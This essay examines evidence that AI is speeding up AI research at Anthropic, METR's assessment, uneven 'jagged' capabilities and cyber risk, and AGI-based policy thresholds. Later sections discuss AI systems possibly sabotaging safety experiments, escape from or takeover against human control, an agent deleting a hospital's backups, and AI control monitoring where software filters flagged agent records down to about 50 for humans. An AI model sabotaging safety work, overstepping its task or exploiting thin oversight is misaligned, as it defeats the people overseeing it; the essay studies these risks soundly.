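The figures on code come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) describes as a warning that AI may soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. "Merged" code is code that the company has accepted into its software. Progress can be much smaller than the amount of code suggests, because AI also makes it easy to write code of little value. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes the guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

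In a note for METR (July 2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated a larger gain. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that each line is as good as before. In his simplest economic model, eight times as much code then lets researchers get about 2.8 times as much done (8^0.5).

The answer hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution, σ, between coding and other work. If coding becomes *A* times as fast, it used to take a share β of the time, and researchers now divide their time in the best way, the standard model implies that code output rises by a factor *M* and research output by a factor *U*:

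M = A^σ / (βA^(σ−1) + 1 − β)

U = (βA^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 1 (limit of the formula) | 8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because researchers would have to spend most of the time they saved on other work. The eightfold rise seems to rule that out. Even at σ = 0.3, coding would have to be 114 times as fast to produce that rise, which is hard to believe. Much of the new code is probably worth less than the old. If eight times as much code is worth only three times as much, the gain at σ = 1 falls from 2.8 to 1.7.

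Kwa says the conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. A commenter on his post describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Someone also has to check the code, and human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Which parts of research AI leads

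The 26% figure is more informative because it covers the whole research process. According to Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, Anthropic divided its model development work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each one AI did. Claude "leads" a task if it takes a general request, does most of the work and has a person approve the result. The share of work it led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. No part of the work was fully automated.

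The ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of them 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the scale is imprecise whoever uses it. AI leads 26% of the work, but how much this speeds up research depends on the time it saves. If those tasks used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be smaller, because people still have to approve the results, or larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

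Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks suggests where research still depends on people. According to Globaia's summary, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and starting training runs. People still choose what to work on, allocate computing power and decide what the company releases, with AI only helping them think. These ratings are Epoch AI's best guesses about typical practice. They fit the experiment in which agents did all the engineering for two research projects but dropped promising ideas too early.

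Staff impressions are the weakest evidence. The figure of 12 comes partly from informal polls on Slack and is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions like this accurately. Someone who is much faster at their own work may also spend the time they save waiting for a training run.

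Experiments that compare work with and without AI would be more convincing, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many software developers refused to join its trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Developers who benefit most from AI were probably more likely to refuse, so the trial likely underestimates the speed-up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

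METR tried to measure progress in the models themselves. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

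The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

The result also depends on how the index is built. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that different assumptions about the spread of difficulty among test tasks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The results vary because the index's spacing is uncertain. If points near the top are easier to gain than points lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

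Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic had fallen behind in 2025 and was catching up, but it may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests. METR settled on roughly double and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

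METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI's help. By substituting more experiments for better judgement in this way, a system with mediocre judgement could speed up research.

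METR's doubling includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's own contribution is about 2^0.8, or 1.7 times. That fits Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", better than the headlines suggest. But according to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version of the August report, where it put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

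Outsiders can't check most of this. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but Anthropic supplied the data and had the right to redact the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but argues that the details would have shown other companies how to go faster.

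### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

If AI makes research faster, the next AI arrives sooner and might make research faster still. Whether this continues depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose each generation of models makes research *g* times as fast, but the next takes *f* times as much research to develop. Each generation then takes *f*/*g* times as long as the one before.

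Suppose each generation of AI multiplies research speed by *g*, and each new generation takes *f* times as much work as the last. If the first generation takes 12 months, with *g* = 1.5 and *f* = 1.3, the next two take 10.4 and 9.0 months. If *f* is 1.8, they take 14.4 and 17.3 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress keeps accelerating only in the first. The tasks still left to people hold down *g*, because better AI programming adds little once most of the time goes on choosing experiments or waiting for results.

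METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its own successors without human help, could be less than a year away. But METR also found that AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

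Two forecasts described by Globaia show how much the pace of AI progress depends on whether each gain speeds up the next. If Anthropic's pace stays at its new level, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain does speed up the next, it will bring four to five years' worth, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All six people who made that forecast expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that could do all of an AI company's programming and judge research ideas as well as its best staff. They call their analysis highly preliminary.

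Three writers for Scheme reply that a one-time jump fits the data equally well. If the jump came from a single larger training run and AI's real contribution is only a speedup of 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence (AI far beyond people at nearly everything) around 2030. METR's finding about training compute counts somewhat against the training-run explanation, and its newest data made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Still, one year of faster progress at one company is very little evidence for a self-sustaining loop. It is better evidence that AI can substantially speed up research without being a complete researcher.

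### Dangerous peaks

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, even though the model was still far behind people on everyday questions about pictures and had trouble inserting tubes into a rack. Neither weakness would make it much harder for the model to break into a computer network.

A system's strongest ability can therefore matter more than its average. A model that is excellent at hacking and poor at everything else might have a lower average score than a harmless model with broader abilities. Morris and colleagues warn that an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could compromise banks or power grids before defences are ready. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents in 2026, when systems still did not match people at every task.

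Unevenness may also favour attackers over defenders, because attackers choose where to strike. Suppose a company has 50 separate systems, and an attacking AI has a 5% chance of breaking into each one. The attacker has a 92% chance of getting into at least one, which leaves the defenders only an 8% chance of protecting them all. Defenders can examine their software before attackers see it and limit the damage from a single break-in, but they still need to be competent almost everywhere, while an attacker can succeed with one strong method.

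A system's weak skills can also make its strong ones more dangerous. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. For example, an agent asked to free up storage might delete a hospital's only backups. A less capable agent might make the same mistake in judgement but fail to get past the protections on the files.

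Measuring only dangerous skills would miss this kind of risk. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing models on both their strengths and their weaknesses, because a persuasive model that often gets facts wrong poses a different danger from a model that is skilled at hacking but that users can easily trick into misbehaving. They say researchers still need to find out how measures of jaggedness relate to actual harm.

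### The case for broad competence

Many of the worst outcomes would require more than one outstanding skill. Morris and colleagues give the example of planning a biological attack, which requires reasoning, technical knowledge and the ability to combine them. They argue that a highly uneven system may be less likely to escape human control, because it can't carry out a complicated plan across several fields and depends on people to fill in the gaps. On this view, steady improvement in a model's weakest abilities could be a more important warning than another record in mathematics.

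Being bad at one task can stop an AI that acts alone. Suppose a plan has five stages, and an AI has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the last. The whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. But if a human accomplice has an 80% chance of completing the last stage, the plan succeeds about 52% of the time. Uneven abilities therefore offer more protection against an AI that acts by itself than against people who misuse one.

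To transform the economy, AI would also have to do many kinds of work, including physical work. Toner observes that many people now define AGI as AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, which is already a very uneven kind of ability. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even unlimited free cognitive work raises output by only about a fifth at their preferred elasticity. Faster AI research needs less physical work than the rest of the economy, but it still depends on chip factories and power stations, which a model can't build.

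Morris and colleagues think a system with very low general ability is unlikely to affect society much, however good it is at mathematics, because it would probably also need some minimum of memory or planning. They think a system above that minimum could transform society if it is very strong in the right fields, well before it becomes competent at everything.

How broad an AI's abilities must be therefore depends on the outcome. Hacking requires the least breadth, because the work is digital and attackers can choose their methods. Speeding up AI research requires more skills, but people can supply the ones the AI lacks. Replacing most human labour or taking control from people against their will requires the most breadth. Replacing labour would mean handling the huge variety of tasks in ordinary life, and people resisting a takeover would look for whatever the system does badly.

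### What waiting for AGI would miss

A law or company policy that takes effect only when AGI arrives could therefore come too late for some of the risks that motivated it. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI had not reached that point by mid-2026, judging by the freelance projects, on which Claude Fable 5 matched professionals less than a sixth of the time. A rule using this definition would not have covered Astra's hacking ability or the faster research at Anthropic.

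Forecasts have the same problem. A government might reasonably use the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI, 2050, to plan for the end of most office work, but not to decide when to secure its power grid. Toner prefers to ask how "crazy" things will get and how soon, which allows for different answers in different areas. This question is more useful when asked about a particular event, such as AI doubling the pace of AI research.

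Employment policymakers might find a smoother profile harder to prepare for. Morris and colleagues suggest uneven systems will tend to work alongside people, who remain better at some parts of the job. A more even system might have little effect until it becomes cheaper than a worker, and then replace that worker completely. This is only a hypothesis, but it suggests governments can't treat low unemployment as evidence that AI is still weak.

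Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI's effect on research, which models could cross before reaching AGI. The threshold has been difficult to apply because it depends on good evidence of whether a model has crossed it. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

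A rule triggered by a product launch might miss the period when a model most affects research. Models that Anthropic trained between July and October were helping its researchers before the public could use them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre where Toner works, says that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Regular reports to a regulator would help if they covered models in internal use.

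Measuring general ability is still useful, even though each consequence needs its own threshold. Any list of dangerous skills will leave out those that nobody has thought of, and Morris and colleagues expect sudden peaks to become more likely as a model's general level rises. "AGI" is also a convenient shorthand for a long list of abilities.

### Whether protective uses keep up

AI can also reduce these risks by finding software flaws for defenders or helping researchers make later models safer. These protective abilities may be among the last to arrive, so Toner's advice not to wait for general progress applies to them.

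This is plausibly because a program can quickly confirm that an attack gives access to a test computer, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. It is much harder to confirm that a system has no remaining flaws, or that a model will behave well in untested situations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also raises the possibility that AI systems doing safety research could sabotage the experiments. If so, a company might get a lot of safety research that it could not trust.

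People will probably remain involved in AI research for some time if progress stays uneven. Toner sees this as encouraging for AI control, an approach that uses monitoring and restrictions to limit harm from systems whose goals may differ from people's. But limited human attention weakens this approach too. According to Globaia, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week in August 2026. Other software sorted them, and about 50 a week reached a human reviewer, so safety depends largely on how well AI picks those 50.

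Companies can influence how far protection lags behind by deciding how much computing power to give it. In one week of July 2026, safety work received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for research and development, and 12% of the computing power used by AI systems doing research. Both figures are probably too low, because Anthropic classed work as capabilities work if it helped capabilities and safety equally. A single week also can't show whether the share is rising.
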